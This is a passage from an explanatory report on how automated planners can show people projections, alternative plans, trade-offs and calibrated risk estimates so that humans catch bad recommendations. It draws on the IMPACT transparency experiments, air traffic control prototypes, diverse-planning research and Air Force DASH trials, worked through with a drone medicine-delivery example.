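| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.4 | 51.5–54.0 | 57.5–58.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0 | 70.2–71.7 | 70.1–72.3 |

The two weaker models succeeded less often with the written predictions. Even perfect foresight added little, although rollouts helped when the agent had no tutorial. Nguyen and colleagues traced many of the remaining failures to judges that did not detect progress or completion even when shown the real future.

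The judges were fairly small models, so the result does not carry over directly to people or to stronger systems. It does separate the accuracy of a projection from the reader's understanding of what it means for the task, and a projection needs both. The method of saving and restoring is also useful when an agent works on files or code, because a designer can try the plan on a copy and show the user the real result. This is harder when the plan sends an email or a payment, because a copy of the computer doesn't include the person who receives it.

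### The IMPACT experiments

Several experiments have tested whether people judge plans better when they see projections. Two came from IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project on managing teams of uncrewed vehicles. Both used displays based on the levels of the SAT model.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a planner offered a main plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the main plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the planner's reasoning, in text and in a pie chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed projections and uncertainty,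 with faded wedges in the chart and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The rates of proper use and correct rejection come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The figures for the basic display follow from the improvements the review reports. The last column combines the two rates for five right plans and three wrong ones.

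| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Reasoning added | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Projections and uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People with the basic display did little better than the 62.5% that a participant would have scored by accepting every main plan. Adding reasoning improved the rates of proper use and correct rejection by similar amounts. The last addition barely changed proper use but raised correct rejection, the ability a display most needs to support, by 14 percentage points. Workload and response time did not increase.

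Because the fullest display in that experiment added projections and uncertainty together, the results cannot show which of them helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, separated them in a similar experiment with 53 students. The planner again offered two plans and was right in five of eight missions. One display gave the planner's reasoning. A second added projections, such as which vehicle would arrive first and how well each plan would do on time, fuel and sensor coverage. A third also included statements of uncertainty. Each statement identified information the planner lacked and the assumption it had made, for instance that a search would be short because the vehicles would find the man quickly.

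| Measure | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | Rose with each addition | Best with uncertainty added |
| Workload | No increase | No increase |
| Response time | No increase | Longer with more information |
| Trust in the planner | Rose | Rose for its ability to analyse information |
| Usability ratings | Rose | Appeared to fall with uncertainty added |

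How much the projections contributed on their own remains unclear. Proper use was lowest with reasoning alone and highest with uncertainty, but as Bhaskara points out, Stowers and colleagues did not report whether these differences were significant. The fullest display may have worked because it named an assumption that the participant could check against the intelligence reports, which a bare percentage would not have allowed.

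The slower responses may come from the layout. Stowers and colleagues moved much of the explanation into text and sliding scales below the map, which left more to read. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), by several of the same researchers, compared a basic display with one that added reasoning, then one that also added uncertainty. It also found that people chose better but responded more slowly with the fuller displays, with no significant rise in workload.

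People did not always like the information that helped them. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, a paper on two of these studies, warns that showing uncertainty may harm usability and trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that trust rose as displays showed more information but stopped rising once they included uncertainty. The planner was wrong in three missions out of eight, so it is not a problem that trust stopped rising. A designer who relied on user ratings alone might have removed the information that helped people catch errors.

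The conditions in both experiments favoured the participants. They met a bad plan every few minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert, and they had received the information the planner lacked. A dispatcher whose planner fails once in a hundred flights would have less reason to read a note about its assumptions.

### Projections on a ground robot's display

A projection helps only if people use it. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students watch a simulated robot vehicle that travelled with soldiers. Fifteen saw icons for the current state of the vehicle's resources (sensors, battery, mechanics and communications). Another fifteen saw these icons and map zones that would help or hinder the vehicle, such as rough terrain or possible shelling. The last fifteen saw all this, plus icons for the expected state of each resource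 at the end of the route and fainter colours for uncertain zones.

Afterwards, Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display people had used or found useful. Twelve of the fifteen people in the group with projections named the current-status icons, but none named the predicted icons or the uncertain zones. This group also did not answer questions about the situation significantly better than the group with reasoning alone.

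The questions help explain this. They covered which resources were in good condition, what the robot had just passed through and why a resource had dropped, but not what would happen next, so participants did not need a forecast. The predicted icons also looked very similar to the current ones, and Boyce and colleagues suggest making them more distinct. They say the study is better treated as a pilot because its groups were small.

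*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reviews a later experiment, with a redesigned display for the same robot, that did test how well people could predict the robot's future state. Each participant used four versions of the display while also watching for threats. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included projections than when it showed only status, or only status and reasoning. They also understood the robot's reasoning better with projections than with status and reasoning alone. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, in contrast to the IMPACT results. However, these participants only monitored the robot and did not have to choose between plans, where knowing a recommendation's weak point can change the decision.

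### A minimal display for air traffic control

Air traffic controllers watch many aircraft at once and have little time to read explanations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a planner that proposes instructions for every aircraft in a sector. Like the drone's planner, it copies the current situation into a simulator. It projects up to an hour ahead and repeats the process every few seconds. The tests include changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.

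Unlike the drone's planner, Mallard summarises its rollouts as a pass or a fail rather than a percentage. It is meant to accept a plan only if the aircraft stay safely apart in every scenario it tests. This suits air traffic control because the safety limit is fixed. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart.

For live work, Kent and colleagues propose a deliberately minimal display of the planner's intent. It would show each aircraft's proposed path, the points where the planner expects to issue an instruction, the instructions ready for review, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers could call up the planner's reasoning but would not see it by default. A fuller display for training would let them move along a timeline of projected events. They could watch, for example, one aircraft descend through another's level 13 minutes from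 now, then see which solution the planner chose.

Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested either with controllers. The IMPACT results give some reason for caution, since students there rejected more bad plans when they could see the reasoning. But a trained controller may spot a bad plan from the path alone, and the students handled one mission at a time.

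*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from early sessions with two other agents from the same British research project, Hawk and Falcon. Controllers were asked to think aloud while they watched the agents direct simulated traffic. Both displays circled the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limited what the agent could do with the selected one. Hawk planned only its next instruction, while Falcon's display also drew complete plans for the selected aircraft and the relevant ones around it.

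The circles let controllers find faults. In one case Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, and the controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They valued Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to follow, and one said "it is a lot to interpret". These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or measure how many errors they caught. The findings do suggest that showing a small piece of reasoning can be worth the screen space. Kent and colleagues do not list the relevant aircraft as part of their minimal display.

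### False precision, stale projections and shared blind spots

A simulator can report a probability to more decimal places than its accuracy justifies. With 1,000 rollouts, chance alone typically moves Plan A's 85% by about one percentage point between batches. With a million, it moves by less than a twentieth of a point, and the display could print 85.03%. But more rollouts don't test whether the wind model is right, and if the forecast is poor, the true chance might be 70%. Coarser displays avoid suggesting accuracy that the planner doesn't have. According to Bhaskara, one version of the ground robot's display showed predicted resource use as one, two or three red blocks, with a half-transparent block for a possible extra amount.

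Projections also go out of date. If the planner simulated Plan A from a wind reading taken ten minutes ago, its 85% estimate may no longer hold. Showing the age of the information can lead people to make worse choices. In an experiment described in the 2018 review of SAT research, a planner recommended route changes for a convoy. Participants chose better routes when the planner gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, they did about as badly as people given no reason. The researchers suspected that participants did not know how to interpret the age.

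A display could do more of this work for the person by comparing the projection with events so far. If Plan A's rollouts put the battery at 62% by now and the real reading is 55%, the projection is no longer sound. The display could also rerun the simulation, as Mallard does. Mallard reduces the problem further by tying actions to conditions instead of clock times. An instruction to turn once two aircraft are more than 5 nautical miles apart still makes sense if the wind delays one of them, whereas an instruction to turn at 14:23 may not.

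An error is hardest to see when the planner and the projection share it. In the example of the broken pad that nobody recorded, the drone charges there in all 1,000 rollouts of Plan B. The simulation repeats the planner's mistake, so it isn't an independent check on the plan, although it looks like one. Kent and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Mallard, where errors in the simulator would affect its decisions. Testing for lost radio contact protects against one failure that somebody anticipated, and the designer of the drone's planner could likewise include rollouts in which the pad does not work.

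When nobody has modelled a failure, the display relies on the person to know about it. The display can help by stating the assumptions shared by all the rollouts, as the fullest IMPACT display did with its assumptions. If it shows "97%, assuming the charging pad works", a dispatcher who has heard that the pad isn't working has a reason to reject the plan.

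## Generating alternatives and showing their trade-offs

A dispatcher who rejects Plan B because the charging pad is broken needs another way to get the medicine to the clinic. The planner can look for alternatives in advance, but it may find hundreds, many of them nearly identical. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) observe in *Planning with Partial Preference Models* that a larger set is more likely to contain the plan a user wants, but may be too large for the user to inspect. The designer needs a short list in which every plan offers something the others don't.

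### Producing plans that differ

Researchers call this task diverse planning. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, define it as finding at most *k* plans, each within a cost limit, that differ from one another as much as possible or by at least a required amount. Without the cost limit, a plan could qualify just by sending the drone in circles first. But a limit that is too strict can exclude useful plans. If the drone's planner kept only plans within ten points of the best score, it would drop Plan C, which scores 75 against Plan B's 86, and a dispatcher might want Plan C if the medicine is the last dose in the region.

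One way to produce alternatives is to change the weights on the objectives and search again. The drone's planner chooses B at 0.2 points per minute of delay, A at 0.6, and C at 0.02.

Another way to generate alternatives, described in *Behaviour Planning* (2024), is to have the planner find a plan, rewrite the problem to exclude that plan and search again. If the planner excludes only that exact sequence of actions, the next result may be the same plan with a pointless extra step. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe a newer method that also excludes the behaviour behind each plan.

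A designer can forbid one key action. If the drone may not charge on the way, the planner finds Plan D, in which the drone lands in a field, waits for the wind to drop and then flies on. Plan D has a 95% chance of success and takes 70 minutes, so it scores 95 − 14 = 81, more than A or C. It gives the dispatcher a fallback that does not depend on the pad.

### Measuring the distance between plans

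Instead of forbidding particular actions, a designer can require every pair of plans on the list to be a minimum distance apart. Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between plans *p* and *q* by their actions:

δ(*p*, *q*) = 1 − |*A*(*p*) ∩ *A*(*q*)| / |*A*(*p*) ∪ *A*(*q*)|

Here *A*(*p*) is the set of actions in plan *p*. The fraction is the number of actions the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either plan. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

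Suppose Plan A is to fly to the clinic, land and release the medicine. Plan B is to fly to the pad, charge, fly from the pad to the clinic, land and release the medicine. The two plans contain six different actions and share two of them, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A copy of Plan B with a minute of hovering added shares five of six actions with the original, so its distance from Plan B is about 0.17. A minimum distance of 0.5 would keep A and B on the list and exclude the copy.

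The measure can also overstate the difference between plans. If there is a second charging pad across the road, a plan that uses it differs from Plan B in the names of three actions. The two plans share only two of eight actions, so the distance between them is 0.75, although most dispatchers would consider them the same plan. Nguyen and colleagues offer other measures that compare the states a plan passes through or how each action prepares for later ones. In one of their examples, two plans have no actions in common but are only 0.5 apart when measured by their states.

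*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) argues that a measure of how plans differ should use the same information that the person who modelled the problem uses to tell them apart. Polyscene applies a similar idea to scenario planning, in which analysts prepare for several possible futures. An analyst names the few facts that matter, and the program returns one scenario for each reachable combination of their final values. In a study of conflict between six countries, which form 15 pairs, 32,768 combinations of wars were possible. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios. A drone display could similarly show one plan for each way of delivering the medicine (direct flight, flight with a stop, or road), so that stops at either of the two charging pads would count as one option.

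Nguyen and colleagues also compared finding all *k* plans at once with finding them one at a time, where each new plan must differ enough from the earlier ones. The one-at-a-time method solved significantly more problems, but a poor early choice can leave no acceptable plan to add.

### Removing dominated plans

A plan is dominated if another plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Plan B dominates Plan D because it is more likely to succeed and takes less time.

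| Plan | Chance of success | Time | Compared with Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 30 minutes | 25 minutes sooner, 12 points less likely to succeed |
| B | 97% | 55 minutes | |
| C | 99% | 120 minutes | 65 minutes later, 2 points more likely to succeed |
| D | 95% | 70 minutes | 15 minutes later, 2 points less likely to succeed |

The planner compares each plan with every other one and removes any that are dominated. Four plans require only six comparisons. Plan D is dominated, so no choice of weights can rank it first, provided that the dispatcher prefers more success and less delay.

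However, the check depends on which measures the table includes and on whether its figures are right. Plan D might avoid flying over a school, which neither column records. It would also still work if the charging pad failed, so by discarding it the planner would lose the best fallback for a failure the dispatcher may know about. The display can leave D out of the main comparison and still offer it with the label "if the charging pad is out of order".

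### Exchange rates

No remaining plan is better than another on both time and success, so the dispatcher has to decide how many points of success a minute is worth. Plan A takes 25 minutes less than B but scores 12 points lower on success, so it is better than B only if a minute is worth more than 12/25, or 0.48 points. Plan C scores 2 points higher than B but takes 65 minutes longer, so it is better than B only if a minute is worth less than 2/65, or about 0.03 points.

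| Value of one minute | Best plan |
|---|---|
| More than 0.48 points | A |
| Between 0.03 and 0.48 points | B |
| Less than 0.03 points | C |

This is more useful than a single score, which hides the weight of 0.2. A dispatcher can see that the weight would have to more than double for A to become the best plan, so they don't need to settle on an exact value. They can also see which plan is better if they think a minute matters far more than usual for this patient.

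The same reasoning can help a designer decide which plans to show. Nguyen and colleagues handle an unknown weight by giving each possible weight a probability and averaging the score of the best plan on the list across those weights. If every value from 0 to 1 point per minute is equally likely, a list containing only B averages 69.5. Adding A raises the average to about 72.9, while adding C raises it by only 0.03. A display with room for one plan beside B should therefore show A, unless the designer has reason to think that very low weights are common.

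However, varying the weights can miss good plans. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with seven plans that differ in time and cost. Five of the plans are not dominated, but only three of those are best for at least one weight. For the drone, a Plan E that follows a sheltered valley might have an 89% chance of success and take 45 minutes. No plan dominates it, yet A or B scores higher at every weight. If the patient needs the medicine within 50 minutes, B and C arrive too late, and E is more likely to succeed than A. A planner that only varied the weight would never find E, but one that searched again with a 50-minute time limit would.

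### Trade-off explanations for probabilistic planners

A table of figures becomes harder to read as more measures are added, and some planners describe the comparison in words. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for Markov decision processes, planning problems where each action can lead to several states with known probabilities. Its example is a robot that delivers packages in a building, with the aim of keeping its travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusion into private areas low.

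The method looks for one alternative per objective. To find a faster route, for instance, the planner caps travel time below that of its recommended route. It then gives time a small weight and searches for the best undominated plan within the cap. If no route is faster, users see an explanation that the recommended time is already the best possible.

If the required improvement is very small, the alternative can be almost identical to the recommended plan. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that such an alternative may not help people understand the trade-off. They suggest requiring a larger improvement and treating it as a target rather than a strict limit, so the planner can still show a plan that falls slightly short of it.

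A template turns the result into a short explanation, which for the drone would read roughly: "I could arrive 25 minutes sooner by flying straight on. However, this would lower the chance of success by 12 points. I decided not to because the time saved is not worth the lower chance of success." The last sentence gives the dispatcher something to dispute because it states a preference rather than a fact about the flight.

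Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations online with 106 people, seven of whom they excluded for giving invalid answers. Each participant received a price for every unit of time, collision and intrusion, such as $1 per second of travel, and then judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios. In the other half it was not, because the robot had planned with different weights. All participants saw the route on a map with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with an explanation of the trade-offs, while the 49 in the control group did not.

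The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). A ratio of odds is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities, so it is easy to misread. The study's regression coefficients imply roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and scenario:

| Robot's route | Route and figures only | With trade-off explanation |
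|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Proper use (top row) and correct rejection (bottom row) both improved. Without an explanation, people missed more than half of the routes that did not suit their prices, and they were about as confident in those cases as when the route was right.

The explanation group saw alternatives that the control group did not, and some of these were probably cheaper at the participant's prices. People could have found the better route by adding up its cost, without using the wording. The study therefore supports showing alternatives with their trade-offs, but cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the alternatives. It also tested only mismatched weights, with the robot's estimates always correct, so it does not show whether such explanations would help a dispatcher whose planner has the wrong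 information about a charging pad.

### Repairing a plan already under way

Changing a plan that is already under way can waste work people have done. A nurse may already be waiting at the landing area, and the dispatcher may have checked every step. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues) compares replanning from scratch with repairing the existing plan, and proposes judging the results partly by how close they stay to the original. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in one set of the *Plan stability* tests, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%.

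Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in travel planning in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. They took itineraries that a traveller had accepted and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Of the 500 cases, 375 had a valid repair, and in the other 125 the program had to detect that there was none. One program used a language model to read the request and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. Another replaced the broken part of the old itinerary and changed more of it only if necessary.

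| Measure | New itinerary | Repaired itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result overall | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Average number of changes | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Original arrangements kept | 65% | 93% |

The success rates differ by a single case, so comparing only success rates would miss a large difference for the traveller. But the replanning program wasn't designed to produce itineraries similar to the old one, and a program that was might keep more of it. When several bookings failed at once, replanning with the strongest language model tested succeeded most often.

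Tewari treats the amount of change as a price in the planner's score. Suppose the clinic's landing area closes while Plan B is under way. A repaired plan moves the landing to the car park, changes two steps and scores 82. A new plan uses a different route and handover point, changes six steps and scores 84. If every changed step costs *s* points, the repaired plan is better when

82 − 2*s* > 84 − 6*s*,

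which means that *s* must be more than 0.5. Tewari argues that as replanning becomes cheap, the only remaining reason to keep a plan is that other people depend on it. The structure of the plan matters too. In a chain of five steps where each depends on the one before, a failure at a random step means rechecking three steps on average, counting the one that failed. Five independent steps would need only one check.

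Counting changed steps is a crude way to measure disruption. Moving the landing by a few metres may affect nobody, while changing who receives the medicine could break a promise to the clinic. *The Metrics Matter!* (2014) contrasts researchers who want to keep the plan stable with those who want to protect the commitments people have made based on it. It argues that methods designed for one aim do not necessarily serve the other. A display can serve both by marking the changed steps and naming the people each change affects.

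### Machine-generated courses of action

Military staffs call their alternatives courses of action, and they usually have little time to prepare them. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision-support system from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that generates and simulates thousands of them. Sixteen platoons can be arranged across 14 possible locations in about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways. The system starts with 256 arrangements that cover the range of possibilities and improves on the best, so in a case with ten platoons it needs to evaluate only about 4,500. It can then group arrangements with similar placements and outcomes, which gives the decision-maker a few clusters to consider.

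The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the opposing force follows fixed routes however the fighting goes. All the options share these assumptions, so generating more of them doesn't protect against an opponent who reacts. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes comparing options on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. It also calls for an interface that shows the phase at which each option gains or loses its advantage. A commander could then check whether a plan's high rating depends on a phase that the simulation models badly.

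The US Air Force has compared human and machine options in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, held in 2025, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without them, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need five hours to check the options for a single problem. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked, and that a general said people would have to confirm the plans' viability for the foreseeable future.

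The third experiment, in September 2025, involved operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the main results:

| | Best machine tool | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate options | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| Options judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports other caveats from the colonel in charge. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and most of those people had experience only in air operations. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational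 use, and generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

These figures measure the quality of the options, not of the decisions people made with them. If 97% of a tool's options are viable, someone still has to notice the other 3%, and a viable option may not be the best one. One participant called some of the machine's output "80% solutions" that people could build on. The programme continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related test, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another DASH experiment in September.

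### Number, order and wording

There is little direct evidence on how many options to show. Sukkerd and colleagues gave people up to three alternatives, and the cockpit system that Zhang and colleagues tested recommended up to three airports, but neither study varied the number. Three or four plans is a reasonable starting point when each has a distinct advantage, and a dispatcher with time can ask for more.

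If the display sorts plans by the planner's score, the dispatcher reads its top choice first and compares the other plans to it. Early recommendations affected how pilots compared routes, so an order that doesn't depend on the score may be safer. For example, the display can list the drone's plans by time, as A, B, C, and still mark B as the recommendation. The order should stay the same when the figures update, or a dispatcher in a hurry may select the wrong row.

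Wording can change how people regard the planner even when the plan is the same. In another of the IMPACT experiments, the planner named either a flaw or a strength of its chosen plan. *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* reports that people viewed the planner more favourably and trusted it more when it named a flaw. The effect occurred at every level of transparency and seemed especially strong when the display gave little other information.

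The result supports including the drawbacks of a recommended plan, such as "Plan B arrives 25 minutes later than Plan A". But a planner that always mentioned a trivial flaw might gain people's trust while its serious errors went unnoticed, and people would have few ways to find those errors if the display showed little else. The safest wording gives each plan's gains and losses together, in the same units for every plan.

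### Weak options and missing options

A list of alternatives can make the planner's preferred plan look better than it is. If the dispatcher sees B beside only D and a still worse plan, B looks better in every comparison and seems the obvious choice, but the dispatcher won't learn from the list that A would arrive 25 minutes sooner. This can happen unintentionally, because a planner that looks only for variations on its best plan will tend to find slightly worse versions of it.

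A designer can guard against this by including an alternative only if some weight, deadline or failed assumption would make it the best plan on the list. Plan A is best if a minute is worth more than 0.48 points, Plan E if the deadline is 50 minutes, and Plan D if the charging pad is broken. Printing the condition beside each plan also lets the dispatcher see when to choose it.

It is harder to guard against the planner missing a good plan, as happened with the western route in the flight-planning experiment. Polyscene's scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the production stops of January 2024. Relaxing a planner's limits and searching again can recover a route that those limits excluded, but not a plan that needs an action missing from the model.

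For example, a pharmacy ten minutes from the clinic might have the same medicine and someone with a motorbike who could deliver it. The drone's planner has no action for borrowing medicine, so changing the weights or the minimum distance will not produce this plan. If the comparison had an empty row, the dispatcher could add the plan there. The planner could not estimate the plan's chance of success, so the dispatcher would have to phone the pharmacy and enter the figures by hand.

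## Stating risk and uncertainty

A dispatcher who phones the pharmacy and types in "90%" knows the figure is a guess. The planner's 85% for Plan A looks more reliable because it comes from 1,000 rollouts, but it could be less accurate. To decide how far to rely on the planner's figure, the dispatcher needs to know what could make it wrong.

### Four sources of uncertainty

| Source | Example for Plan A | What would help |
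|---|---|---|
| Chance within the model | Gusts bring down 150 of the 1,000 simulated drones | A safer plan |
| Too few rollouts | Another 1,000 rollouts might give 840 arrivals or 860 | More rollouts |
| Errors in the inputs | The real headwind is stronger than the forecast | A newer forecast, or a wind reading from the drone |
| What the model leaves out | A crane blocks the approach to the clinic | Someone who knows about the crane |

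The error from using too few rollouts is the easiest to calculate. If a fraction *p* of *n* rollouts succeed, the typical size of this error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = √[0.85 × 0.15/1,000] ≈ 0.011.

About 95% of batches of rollouts will give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the one an unlimited number of rollouts would give. For Plan A, this margin is 2.2 percentage points either way, so the display could show "83% to 87%".

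Now suppose the headwind turns out 20% stronger than forecast. The planner reruns the simulation with that wind and only 600 drones arrive. If there is a 30% chance of the stronger wind, and the forecast is otherwise right, the chance of arrival is

0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60% = 77.5%.

That is well below the interval, which looks precise but does not reflect the larger error. Even a 9% chance of the stronger wind brings the estimate below the interval.

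The correction could also change the dispatcher's choice. At 77.5%, Plan A scores 71.5 instead of 79 and falls behind Plan C's 75. The 30% is a judgement, which a designer might base on how often past forecasts were wrong. If nobody can supply that figure, the display can give both results: "85% if the forecast is right, 60% if the headwind is 20% stronger". A dispatcher who has just heard from another pilot can then decide which applies.

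*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) breaks a machine's confidence into five judgements, several of which lie outside any simulation. The judgements are whether the expected outcomes meet the user's standard, whether the planner's search method is good enough, whether its model and data match the world, whether it has understood what the user wants, and how well it has performed before. The paper gives detailed methods for only the first two. Separating the judgements is useful because different problems need different fixes, such as more computing time for a poor search or a conversation with the user about a misunderstood goal.

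### Calibration and the Brier score

A planner is well calibrated if its stated chances match how often things happen. Of all the flights it gives an 80% chance of arriving, about 80% should arrive. The Brier score measures how good a set of such predictions is, with lower scores being better. It is the average, across all flights, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for arrival, 0 for failure).

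Suppose three planners predict the same ten flights, of which eight arrive.

| Planner | Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% for every flight | 0.16 |
| Y | 97% for every flight | 0.19 |
| Z | 95% for six calm flights, which all arrive, and 50% for four windy ones, of which two arrive | 0.10 |

For Planner X, each arrival contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Planner Y scores worse because its forecasts are overconfident.

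Unlike Planner Z, Planner X doesn't show the dispatcher which flights to worry about, even though it is perfectly calibrated on them. Researchers measure this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. X and Y both score 0.5, while Z scores about 0.88.

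The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is *p* and the planner states *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. For Plan A, with a true chance of 77.5% and a stated 85%, chance contributes 0.174 to the expected score and the planner's error adds only 0.006. A few flights would not reveal an error of that size. It would take about 120 flights in similar conditions to measure the arrival rate to within 7.5 points, so a small operator would do better to check the wind forecast directly than to wait for a track record.

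### Words, numbers, pictures and assumptions

A display can state the same risk in several ways.

| Format | Example for Plan A | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Likely to arrive" | People may not know what range the word covers |
| Percentage | "85% chance of arrival" | Gives no sign of what the figure rests on |
| Frequency | "17 of 20 simulated flights arrive" | A reader may take it for a record of real flights |
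| Interval | "83% to 87%" | Covers only the errors that the planner calculated |
| Sample outcomes | A typical flight, a late one and a failed one, drawn on a map | Three flights do not show how often each result happens |
| List of assumptions | "Assumes the forecast headwind" | Gives no probability, and someone has to check it |

Showing uncertainty as numbers has not clearly improved people's decisions in experiments. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews studies in which people given numerical probabilities decided no better, and sometimes worse, than people given words. In one experiment it describes, by Finger and Bisantz, operators had to tell hostile objects from friendly ones using icons that became less distinct as uncertainty grew. Operators did better with these icons alone than with a probability printed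 beside them. In another, by Riveiro and colleagues, the display used circles to mark uncertain positions and thicker lines to mark doubtful sensor readings. Its users needed significantly fewer attempts to make a final identification.

These were classification tasks. A dispatcher weighing 25 minutes against 12 points in the chance of success needs the numbers, because a blurred icon does not show whether the trade is worthwhile.

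Percentages are hardest to read near the ends of the scale. Cha and colleagues note that going from 50% to 55% raises the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, whereas going from 95% to 99% raises them from 19:1 to 99:1. Plan B's 97% and Plan C's 99% look almost the same, but Plan B fails three times as often. Writing "3 failures in 100" and "1 failure in 100" makes the difference easier to see.

Formats can also be combined. In a study of household robots, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read a robot's estimate that it would put a can in a basket "3/5 times, or 60% of the time". The same screen described the expected failure, dropping the can on the counter, and reported that the robot had succeeded at a similar task 7 times out of 10. Readers can also see from such a record how much evidence there is. Seven successes in ten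 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, a range that readers could not infer from "70%" alone. Counts of rollouts can mislead, however, because "850 out of 1,000" sounds like a great deal of evidence even though every rollout used the same forecast.

The evidence for listing a planner's assumptions is strongest when people must choose between plans and have information that the planner lacks, as in the second IMPACT experiment. Cha and colleagues conclude that marking an outcome as uncertain can help even without a number, especially if the display shows the reason, such as an unknown road condition near the east gate. A coding agent can flag the assumptions in its plan in the same way.

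### An experiment with confidence labels

Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether people make better use of a machine's advice when they can also see how confident it is. In their experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission they chose between two uncrewed vehicles, aided by a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the display also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students had learned in training that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. All the students used both a sparse display and a fuller one that showed the planner's calculations and projected outcomes.

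The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. But when the label was "somewhat confident", people rejected more recommendations, both wrong and right, took longer and reported a higher workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly. The labels had much the same effect with either display, although Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the fuller display more closely. The fuller display improved accuracy, mainly by getting people to accept more of the right recommendations, but it did not help them reject the wrong ones.

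The labels may have failed partly because, with two options and advice that is right 60% of the time, accepting the advice is still the better choice unless the person's own check is more accurate. The label was therefore a warning to be careful, but it didn't make refusal the better choice or show where the mistake might be.

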